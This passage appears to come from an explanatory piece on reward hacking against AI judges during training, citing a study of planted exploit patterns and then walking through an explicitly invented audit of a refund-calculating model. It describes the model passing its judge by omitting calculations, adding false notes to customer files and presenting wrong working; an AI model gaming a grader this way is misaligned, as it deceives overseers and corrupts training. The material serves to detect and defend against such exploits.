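The most dangerous pattern can also change. In three of the six runs where Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, the second pattern replaced the first before training ended. In two of those three runs, it did so after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Before training, the second pattern's exposure had looked too low for it to spread. The experimenters checked 200 answers every 10 steps, and an audit every 100 steps could have missed the change.

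### An invented audit of 1,000 answers

The firm and all the figures in this example are invented. The firm is training a policy model to calculate refunds from customers' invoices, and an AI judge approves or rejects each refund. Before training continues, accountants recalculate 1,000 refunds without showing their results to either model. They find that 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. The judge accepted 570 of the correct ones and 140 of the wrong ones:

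| Pattern among the wrong answers | Number | Accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calculation | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| False note added to the customer's file | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Wrong calculation with full working | 300 | 84 | 28% |
| Company rule that does not apply | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| All wrong answers | 400 | 140 | 35% |

The judge passed 71 per cent of the answers, though only 60 per cent were correct. It passed 95 per cent of the correct answers and 35 per cent of the incorrect ones, so its discrimination was 60 points.

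Wrong calculations account for most of the false acceptances, so they do the most damage to the score today. But training favours a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's usual answers. The judge accepts the first two patterns 90 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for all answers, which gives them an average advantage of about

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.71}{\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29}} \approx 0.42$$

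The figure for wrong calculations is about −0.95. The two rare patterns are therefore most likely to spread, and the firm has to block them before it resumes training. Wrong calculations could also gain on hard invoices, where the judge accepts fewer answers overall.

An auditor who counted only intentional manipulation might examine only the 27 false notes. The firm wants correct refunds, so it addresses every route to a wrong one. A program now rejects answers without a calculation, and the judge receives the original customer files without the model's notes. The auditor then has the judge calculate the 300 refunds in the third row, which the model got wrong, and it gets 270 right. If the judge works independently, it should accept at most 10 per cent of the model's wrong answers, so the firm makes it calculate every refund before it sees the model's answer.

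With these changes, the judge accepts 552 of the 600 correct answers and 14 of the 400 wrong ones. The false-positive rate has fallen to 3.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 6 per cent. But the judge now rejects 8 per cent of correct answers instead of 5, and each verdict takes more computation. The answers are the same, but the pass rate has fallen from 71 to 56.6 per cent, which looks like a setback on the training chart. The firm had decided in advance to continue if the top of the interval was below 10 per cent, so it continues.

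Fifty steps later, after the firm has added invoices in foreign currencies, the pass rate is 68 per cent. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, the model's accuracy has risen to

$$\frac{0.68 - 0.035}{0.92 - 0.035} \approx 0.73$$

But the pass rate would also be 68 per cent if accuracy were still 60 per cent and the false-positive rate had risen to 32 per cent. The accountants can tell which happened by recalculating 200 new refunds. They should find about 146 correct refunds if accuracy rose and about 120 if it did not.

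They find 124. The judge accepted 22 of the 76 wrong refunds, or 29 per cent. In 19 of the 22, the model had used the exchange rate from the wrong date, and the judge made the same mistake when it calculated the refund on its own. Having the judge solve the task independently can't catch an error that both models make. The firm discards the last 50 steps of training, sends foreign-currency invoices to the accountants and keeps the judge for the rest. It will try a critic on the foreign-currency invoices, but only after testing whether the critic can spot a wrong exchange rate.
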